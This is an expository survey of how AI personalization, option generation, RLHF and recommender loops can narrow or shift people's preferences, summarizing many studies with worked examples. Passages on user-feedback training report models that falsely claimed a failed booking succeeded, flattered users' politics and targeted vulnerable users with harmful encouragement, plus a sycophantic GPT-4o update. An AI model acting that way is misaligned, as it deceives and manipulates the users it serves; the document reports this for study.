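Giving each person a different default can preserve people's differences, depending on how closely each default follows the person's own preference. Let r be the fraction of a person's difference from the average that the default reproduces, so that everyone's default is the average at r = 0 and what they would have chosen themselves at r = 1. If people move a fraction w of the way from their own preference toward the default, their differences from the average are multiplied by 1 − w(1 − r), and the variance by the square of that.

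The table uses w = 0.4, close to the pull in the pension-advice experiment. The average traveller wants to start at nine, the early riser at seven and the late riser at eleven.

| r | Default for early riser | Early riser's answer | Late riser's answer | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:00 | 7:48 | 10:12 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 8:00 | 7:24 | 10:36 | 64% |
| 1 | 7:00 | 7:00 | 11:00 | 100% |
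| 1.5 | 6:00 | 6:36 | 11:24 | 144% |

Half-accurate personalization therefore still removes about a third of the variance. Above r = 1, the system exaggerates people's differences and makes their preferences diverge. This might happen if it treated one early start as proof that someone loves early mornings.

Even a well-designed system will usually have an r below 1, because when its information about someone is incomplete, the guess with the smallest expected error lies between that person's apparent preference and the mean. If the system's information accounts for half the variance in people's preferences, its best guesses will on average reproduce half of each person's difference from the mean, so r is 0.5. The guesses will also contain errors that differ from person to person. These errors add some variety, which at w = 0.4 raises the remaining variance from 64 to 68 percent of the original.

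There is some evidence that accurate personal suggestions do little harm. In another experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, 197 people watched television shows they hadn't seen before, and some first saw a real system's unaltered prediction of their rating. The ratings of those who saw a prediction were no closer to the predictions, on average or in spread, than the ratings of those who saw no number. But each group had only about 50 people. Every prediction was also between 2.5 and 3.5 stars, so the experiment could not show what happens when a system gives two people very different suggestions.

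## The alternatives people are asked to compare

When a traveller picks a hotel from a list, she shows that she prefers it to the others on the list, but she may still dislike all of them. Suppose hotels differ only in how lively their neighbourhood is, from 0 for a silent mountain village to 10 for the middle of a nightlife district. Three travellers' ideals are 0, 5 and 10, and each picks the hotel closest to her ideal. An AI assistant offers one hotel at 4 and one at 5. The first traveller picks the hotel at 4, and the other two pick the hotel at 5.

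Each choice shows only which side of 4.5 a traveller's ideal lies on. The travellers at 5 and 10 are on the same side, so they will give the same answer however often the assistant asks. The assistant must therefore use its prior to place them on the scale. If its prior for ideals is a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, it will put both of them at about 5.5, which removes the five-point difference between them, and the first traveller at about 3.9. These estimates span less than two points, although the travellers' actual preferences have not changed and still span ten.

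Randomness in people's choices doesn't necessarily help an assistant tell apart a traveller whose ideal is 5 and one whose ideal is 10. If a hotel loses one unit of utility for each point of distance from the ideal, both travellers prefer the hotel at 5 to the hotel at 4 by one unit, and under the Bradley–Terry formula both pick it 73 percent of the time. If the loss is the square of the distance, the first traveller prefers it by 1 unit and the second by 11, so the second picks it practically every time. The assistant could then tell them apart by how consistently they choose, but it would have to repeat the question and assume the right formula. If it offered a hotel at 10, one choice would separate them.

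### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Language models now write many of the alternatives that people compare. In RLHF, for example, raters usually choose between answers that a model has generated. If those answers are all similar, raters can express preferences only about the small differences between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, the ratings won't show who wanted it.

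To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with talking to one's mother or a gift idea for a young niece, and picked the best of four short answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balance between them. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

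Most of the requests used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. People's choices varied widely along both dimensions within every country, and the overall pattern of choices was similar across countries.

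The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41 percent of people's scores were in the region the models covered. Models answering in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

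The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. The main analysis leaves out the times people chose Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, a typical American's score on each rested on only about three choices. With so few choices, people who picked at random from the remaining answers would also have had widely scattered scores, centred on "balanced". Each model's score was averaged over all the requests, which reduces this scatter. The popularity of Llama's answer also suggests that the models' usual values suit many people well enough.

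Developers usually create options by drawing several answers from a model independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, an average of 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one, so a rater who wanted either kind usually had none to choose. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably increase the range of values. These results don't depend on people's scores.

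### Options that differ on purpose

If each answer has a 4 percent chance of being traditional, a set of four drawn separately will include a traditional one about 15 percent of the time. Raising that to 60 percent would take about 23 answers, far more than most people would read. Zhang and colleagues reached 60 percent with four by having the model write them together and telling it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a survival-oriented answer also rose, to 53 percent, although the instruction mentioned neither traditional nor survival values.

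To test whether this helps a model learn what people want, the researchers took the opening requests from the PRISM dataset and built three sets of options for each. The sets were independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and Llama answers produced by negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always favours one kind of value. The researchers trained Llama models on the judge's choices, and the judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 percent means training had no effect.

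The table gives win rates for the larger Llama model after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Value the judge favoured | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
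| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Taking answers from 21 models was hardly better than taking them from one, because most of the models leaned the same way. Deliberately varying the answers helped even with the values that models already favour, since a rater can't express a preference for secular answers if every answer is secular. But when the researchers put ten of the judge's choices in the smaller Llama's prompt instead of training it, the win rate for survival values was lower with negatively correlated answers (43 percent) than with answers from 21 models (49 percent).

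The judge was far more consistent than a human rater, and it also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that better options would reveal preferences the usual ones hide, but a model may learn less from real people's choices. Zhang and colleagues have since used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation opens with three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary one. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose from the same options, so researchers can see where they disagree.

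Models seem able to produce many alternatives that they rarely offer unprompted. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that models gave much more varied answers when they generated them in sequence than when they generated each one separately. On simple questions, with the best prompt, they covered more than 90 percent of the possible answers. A travel assistant could likewise show a few hotels that differ widely instead of the three that rank highest.

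### How similar are AI answers?

The best-known evidence that models resemble one another is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar pairs of answers were on a scale where 1 means the same. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

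Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores look high only when compared with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. They found that pairs of answers to the same request have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when the answers use different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this comparison still shows some convergence.

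Schaeffer and colleagues also reclassified the answers to one of the study's requests, for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90 percent of the original answers they examined and weaving in only 3 percent. Rivers also appeared in 81 percent of the answers from 15 newer models. The corrected figures make the answers look more concentrated, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

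In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. In 28 of 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80 percent of all answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

People repeat one another too, and the river is an ancient metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the Hivemind study has no human answers for comparison. They tried to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Evidence from other tasks suggests that people vary more than models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that writing style also differs more between people than between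 models.

How much models are becoming alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the Hivemind requests.

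*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. It followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. The difference between models changed clearly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. The largest increase was in how models end their answers, which matters little to someone choosing a hotel. But a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content also showed 9.6 percent more distance between models, although embeddings showed 10 percent less. The sentence-level measure matched eight people's judgments of meaning more closely than embeddings did.

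Over the same period, answers from the same model grew more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. The 15 newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also had an average within-model similarity of about 0.8, which is no improvement on the Hivemind result. This repetition matters more for preference elicitation than the growing differences between models, because an assistant that writes its own options normally uses one model. Users would benefit from those differences only if their options came from several models.

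### How one option changes the appeal of another

How people judge an option can also depend on what else is on the list. Psychologists call this a context effect. Suppose hotel A costs $100 a night and is rated 6 out of 10, hotel B costs $150 and is rated 8, and half of travellers choose each. The table uses invented percentages to show how adding a third hotel might change their choices.

| Third hotel | Effect | A | B | Third | Chance that two people differ |
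|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 50% | | 50% |
| $250, rated 9 | Compromise | 20% | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| $160, rated 7 | Decoy | 30% | 70% | 0% | 42% |
| $150, rated 8 | Similarity | 50% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |

Suppose travellers are choosing between hotel A and a more expensive hotel, B. In the compromise effect, adding a luxury hotel makes B the middle option, which feels easier to justify than either extreme. In the attraction effect, the added hotel is a decoy that costs more than B and has a lower rating. Nobody picks it, but it makes B look like a good deal. In the similarity effect, a near-copy of B takes many of the travellers who would have chosen B and few of those who would have chosen A. Travellers then seem to differ more only because those who wanted the same kind of hotel have split between two.

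The Bradley–Terry model assumes none of this happens. When it is extended to more than two options, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer, so adding a copy of B should leave each hotel with a third of the choices. A system that fits this formula to the last row will rate A twice as appealing as B, even though travellers who saw only those two were evenly divided.

The compromise effect draws people toward the same answer if they all see the same list and many of them are torn. A traveller with a firm budget of $100 will still pick A. If people see different lists, the middle option can differ too, so someone who sees hotels at $150, $250 and $400 may be drawn to the one at $250. An assistant that asks everybody whether their budget is low, medium or high gives them all the same middle option.

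Deliberately varied options can still draw people toward the middle if they include a middle option. The main answers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues always included a balanced one between two opposites, and people's scores centred on "balanced". Some people may want balance, and others may have settled for it as a compromise. Showing some people only the two opposites would help to separate these explanations.

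The fourth answer in that survey, Llama's ordinary answer, caused a different distortion. It usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two answers of that kind and one of the opposite kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone choosing at random would then score 0.625 on average instead of 0.5. When the researchers included choices of Llama's answer, people's scores shifted toward self-expression.

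### The price of a wider choice

A wider set of options may include worse ones and take longer to read. The survey partly supports the first concern. Llama's ordinary answer was so popular with Americans that the three deliberately varied answers averaged only 13 percent each. Replacing the ordinary answer with another varied one would have removed most Americans' favourite. In India, though, people usually preferred one of the varied answers. Offering the ordinary answer alongside varied ones, as Community Alignment does, serves both groups.

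Some of the added variety may also be superficial. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings became more varied, and the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

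The complaint about reading time applies more to long lists than to wide ones. Three hotels at 0, 5 and 10 separate all three travellers in the opening example, while ten hotels between 4 and 5 would still leave two of them looking the same. An assistant could offer a wide set early in the conversation and then concentrate on whatever the traveller seems to like. But if it narrows the choice too soon, she won't see the options that would let her correct a wrong guess.

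Sliders can show people a range of versions without making them read each one. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that generates 30 versions of a text and finds up to three main ways the model's internal activity varies between them. A second model names each one, such as "formality" or "urgency", and the user drags a slider to get more or less of it.

Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and by typing instructions to the same model. The sliders took less effort and cut the average time per task from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes. One participant said they couldn't have described the quality that the "dissonance" slider adjusted, but liked having it. The slider may have revealed a preference this person already had or helped to create one.

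People were less sure that the sliders gave them control. Nine people felt more in control with them and seven with typed instructions. They split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. Mallavarapu and Gu did not measure whether the finished texts differed more from person to person.

DimSteer gets its sliders from differences between the model's drafts. If all 30 drafts of a Kyoto itinerary began at eight in the morning, no slider for the starting time would appear, and a traveller who hates early mornings would have to think of that preference herself. The tool lets users type in their own sliders, and 5 of the 16 participants did.

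## Training one model on many people's judgments

RLHF uses the judgments of a limited number of raters to train an assistant that millions of people use. It could narrow preferences, or seem to, in three ways. Pooling merges the judgments of raters who disagree into a single score. Every basic version of RLHF does this, and it needn't change anyone's mind. Shaping changes how raters answer, through the interface, their training or the wording of the question. Preference shift changes what people want, and rewarding a system for approval may reinforce behaviour that causes this.

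### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer short answers and 40 percent always prefer long ones. The reward model gives each kind of answer one score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, short answers win 60 percent of comparisons when their score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the assistant to score well without straying too far from the model it started as, known as the reference model. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient, β, sets the penalty for it. The best trade-off multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, the odds of a short answer after training are

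e^(ln(1.5)/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives short answers 98 percent of the time.

| Raters who prefer short answers | Difference in scores | Short answers at β = 1 | Short answers at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | over 99.9% |

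The assistant would reproduce the raters' split exactly at β = 1, and it exaggerates the majority's lead at lower values. Two raters picked at random disagree about length 48 percent of the time, but two of the tuned assistant's answers differ in length only 3 percent of the time. Tuning has narrowed the assistant's outputs but left the raters' preferences as varied as before.

The formula causes problems when it treats disagreement between people as inconsistency within each person. A 60–40 split could also come from raters who all lean slightly toward short answers and sometimes pick a long one, in which case giving everyone short answers would be reasonable. The reward model can't distinguish these raters from ones who disagree with each other, because its input doesn't identify who made each choice.

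The example also leaves out what people ask. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that people with different preferences tend to write different prompts, so a model trained on pooled judgments can learn to vary its answers with the prompt. Someone who asks for "the gist" may get a short answer, and someone who asks for "everything you know" a long one. Pooling is most harmful when people who want different answers write similar prompts.

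### Counting wins, not strength of feeling

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a standard reward model learns in such cases. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or idea of the task. It proves that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to another answer.

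This rule doesn't account for how much people care. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant lowers utility by one point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning it adds 320 points overall but is preferred in only 20 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it below leaving the grant out.

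A better algorithm can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility in some conditions, for example when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer.

An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with, so pooling doesn't even guarantee that the majority's favorite wins. Suppose people compare a short answer, a long answer and a slightly worse copy of the long one. Everyone prefers the long answer to its copy, but 60 percent of people rank the short answer first and the other 40 percent rank it last. The short answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons. The long answer beats the short one only 40 percent of the time but always beats its copy, so it wins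 70 percent on average and gets the highest score. Training would then steer everyone toward long answers, even though most people prefer the short one.

### Teaching raters to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm, whereas developers usually try to make the algorithm fit people. Participants watched pairs of short clips from a simple game, in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a goal, and chose one clip from each pair. The vehicle loses a point for every move, and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

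People can sensibly judge a clip in at least two ways. They can add up the points scored in it, which the paper calls partial return, or consider how far each decision fell short of the best one available, which it calls regret. The paper's conclusion uses a lottery as an example. Winning is better than losing when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret. A reward model that assumes one standard will infer the wrong preferences from people who use the other.

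The researchers compared three kinds of intervention with a control group. They showed people the relevant number for each clip, taught them to apply one of the standards, or changed the question. The changed question was either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

| Intervention | People in each group | Did answers move toward points scored? | Did answers move toward good decisions? |
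|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No reliable change |

Training in the decision standard did not transfer to a second game, about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning a laborious calculation and then a new set of rules. The untrained group's answers already fitted that standard fairly well, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the original game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions reliably moved people toward its intended standard, and one moved them toward the other standard.

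The interventions mostly helped the algorithm recover the game's true scoring rules. However, when the algorithm assumed that people judged by counting points, it did worse with answers from the group trained to do so than with the control group's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend the method by arguing that it changes how people express preferences but not their underlying reward function. This is convincing in the game, because the researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules and could check the algorithm's estimate against a public, fixed reward function. If the interventions made people's answers more alike, they did so without putting anyone's values at risk.

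The defence is weaker when people bring their own values. Suppose two raters compare a well-planned Kyoto trip that was rained off with a carelessly planned one that went well. One cares about how the holiday turned out, and the other admires good planning. Telling both to judge the planning would hide some of their disagreement, which is partly about which standard to use. And if people construct their preferences while answering, there may be no separate reward function that the intervention leaves unchanged. The experiments didn't test for this, since they measured only how people chose between clips.

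They also measured how well a formula predicted people's choices, not how much people differed. A better fit can occur with either less disagreement or more. If training raises the rate at which people choose in line with their own preferences from 75 to 95 percent, disagreement falls from 38 to 10 percent between two people who want the same thing, but rises from 63 to 91 percent between two people who want opposite things. In the second case, training reveals a difference that careless answers had partly hidden.

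The direct effect on chatbots is limited so far, because most RLHF for language models compares single answers, where the two standards mostly match. The standards differ when raters judge long conversations or an agent's whole sequence of actions, so the instructions raters receive would matter more in those cases.

### When a system can change what people approve of

A system can earn more approval by satisfying people's existing preferences or by changing those preferences to match what it provides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the second possibility mathematically. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function can depend on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions may alter.

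In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the system breaks even after two exposures and is ahead after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at the time of each exposure, over three or more steps, will therefore convert him. He will be satisfied with the result, though he would have objected to it beforehand.

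Carroll and colleagues decide whether the AI has influenced Bob by comparing how his preferences develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The second case is a baseline in the sense used here, and the definition of homogenization adds only a comparison between people. Suppose a travel assistant can reliably book chain hotels but often fails with small inns. It would earn more approval if every traveller came to like chains, which would make their tastes more alike. If it could instead earn the most approval by strengthening each traveller's existing enthusiasm, the same incentive would make their tastes differ more.

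The obvious fixes create other problems. An assistant that always serves a person's initial preferences gives no weight to her later changes of mind, and may even act to prevent them. A shorter planning horizon rules out slow persuasion, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms, which is how a short-sighted recommender ends up serving clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious objective permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. In Bob's case, the system could then do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues expect the objective to be too restrictive in many other cases.

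They see ordinary RLHF as closest to an objective based on the person's final view, since raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins a rater over gets a high rating whether it informed or flattered her. But a system has little chance to reshape the lasting tastes of a paid rater who judges separate answers, and more chance to reshape those of users who return daily and give feedback.

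Who gives the feedback also affects whether a model would influence everyone in the same way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. Those tactics would tend to push people in a common direction. When users give the feedback, the model can pick up cues about each user and adapt its tactics.

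Williams and colleagues tested this by training small open models on feedback from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever side they took. In a simulated therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving the other 98 percent suitable advice.

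These results suggest that training on user feedback could lead a model to influence different users in different ways. If a model that agrees with everyone's politics changed real opinions at all, it would probably push them further apart. But the experiments only show how the assistant changed, not how people would, because the users were language models following instructions.

### Evidence from real users

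Companies have trained chatbots on real users' reactions. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta built a reward model that predicts whether someone will tap a heart on a chatbot's message. They added it to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them.

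Hearts were rare, so the increase was only from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. They clustered in emotional conversations and often came as people said goodbye. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent. Pooling the feedback let a small and unusual set of reactions change the chatbot's tone for everyone.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Han and colleagues treat this as part of a tendency to close conversations early. This could matter more for preference elicitation than the cheerfulness, because the assistant has to guess at preferences it doesn't ask about.

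In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after releasing it.

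People can also approve of conversations they might regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to look for conversations with Claude that risked distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which the assistant scripts someone's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could reward this behaviour, although the study is observational and some users may want to defer to the assistant.

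Apart from this evidence about what people reward, there is evidence that using AI changes what they prefer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI daily, and their preferences shifted from humans toward AI when the conversations turned personal.

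People's preferences shifted in a common direction, but this does not necessarily make them more alike. Training on feedback may not have caused the shift, since people may have found the AI better company than they expected. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people sought advice from a chatbot every day for five days, also attributes several changes over time mainly to repeated exposure. Personalizing the chatbot affected people's attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information too.

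Sycophancy is a more plausible link between training and preference shift. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made a model more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, based on a study with 12 sessions over three weeks. Together, the two papers suggest that training on ratings could change people's preference for human company. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to models trained with and without user feedback and then tracked what those people wanted.

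### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to preserve the differences that pooling removes. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers in the same proportions as a given population would.

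In the 60–40 example, an Overton model might give everyone the same response, a short answer followed by a long one, so each user could find the kind she wanted. A distributional model would give short answers to a random 60 percent of users. A steerable model would let each user choose.

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group. Suppose half the population is younger and half is older, and that 80 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older group like short answers. In the next table, β = 0.1 for both the single model and the group models.

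| Method | Short answers | Chance that two people's answers differ in length | People who get the length they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 98% | 3% | 60% |
| Distributional | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| One model per group | 51% | 50% | 70% |
| Steerable, and everyone chooses | 60% | 48% | 100% |

The distributional model restores all the variety but satisfies fewer people than the uniform one, because it gives short and long answers without regard to who wants them. It is therefore suitable for simulating a population's opinions or showing people alternatives, but poorly suited to choosing one answer for one person.

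Group models do better, but they exaggerate the difference between groups. The share of people who prefer short answers differs by 40 percentage points between younger and older people, while the share who get them differs by 98. Each model still pools the judgments within its group, so nearly everyone in the group gets the same kind of answer. A young person who likes long answers is worse off than before, because she now gets almost none.

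Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which estimate a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide if people disagree about the answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The method detected the hidden disagreement. The answers themselves explained a 0.53 share of the variation in scores for the mixture, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone.

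How a developer uses that range determines whether it protects minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that some raters would strongly dislike. In one version, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts for which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32 to 13 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This caution is desirable for safety, but it would favour bland answers in matters of taste or faith. A religious reply to someone in mourning might delight some people and annoy others, and a system that avoids the risk of annoyance would not offer it to anyone.

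Kirk and colleagues ran the best recent test of personal models with real people. They used people's ratings from the 2023 PRISM dataset to train one model on everybody's judgments and another that also learned a profile for each person. Two years later, 530 of the raters talked to four models without knowing which was which: these two, the untuned model, and one that received a written description of the user. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personal profiles improved only a little on pooled training.

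The small gain from personalization is weak evidence that people want much the same from a chatbot, because it could have other explanations. Each person supplied a limited number of ratings. The training method builds every profile from a shared set of components, which restricts how unusual a profile can be. And the answers people rated in 2023 were short and came from models that mostly leaned the same way, which limited what the ratings could reveal.

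Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models but were far more homogeneous than the real ones. Developers who test pluralistic methods on simulated users may therefore conclude that there is little diversity to preserve.

### If answers converged before training

All these methods start from recorded judgments, so their results carry over any effects of how those judgments were collected. Ghafouri and colleagues warn of this for ratings that never expressed a preference, and it applies equally to real preferences that the elicitation has made more similar.

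Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer long ones, but the rating page labels short answers "recommended." If the label leads raters who prefer long answers to pick short ones half the time, the data will show an 80–20 split. A distributional model that fits these data perfectly will give long answers 20 percent of the time, because the data alone don't reveal that the figure should be 40.

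Individual records may help, depending on how the label influenced raters. If every rater who likes long answers follows the label in half of her comparisons, her record still differs from that of someone who always picks short answers, and a personal model can learn her preference after a few more choices. If half of these raters always follow the label and the other half never do, the pooled data are exactly the same, but the followers' records are identical to those of people who like short answers, so no personal or group model can tell them apart.

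A developer could address this while collecting the data by removing the label from a random selection of comparisons, which would reveal the 60–40 split. Showing each person some comparisons with the label and some without would reveal who had been following it. This takes little extra work if planned in advance, but the information can't be recovered afterwards from the labelled comparisons alone.

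Removing the label won't help if months of short answers have given people a taste for them. Their unlabelled choices would also favour brevity, and a pluralistic model that gave them short answers would accurately reflect what they now want. Whether to restore their earlier taste is a separate question, and Carroll and colleagues' objection to serving a person's initial preferences applies to it, since some of these people may have discovered that they never needed longer answers.

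## Recommendation loops and choices made by AI agents

Recommender systems are usually retrained repeatedly rather than trained once on a single batch of ratings. They show people items they predict those people will like, record which ones people choose, and retrain on those choices. A travel assistant that learns from the plans people accept does much the same, so its earlier guesses become part of the data it uses to make later ones.

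### How the loop works

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give an example with two film watchers. One likes drama and horror, and the other drama and science fiction. The recommender happens to show both a drama first, and both rate it highly. It infers that they like drama, shows them more of it and gets more high ratings. It never learns that one also likes horror and the other science fiction, so it ends up with the same estimate for two people with different tastes. If it had shown both a science fiction film in the second round, only one would have rated it highly, and the system could have told them apart.

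Both viewers rate honestly and neither changes her taste. The preferences the system learns for them become the same because it stops collecting the evidence that would distinguish them. They also end up watching the same things, as long as they choose only from what the system shows them.

### A simulated community

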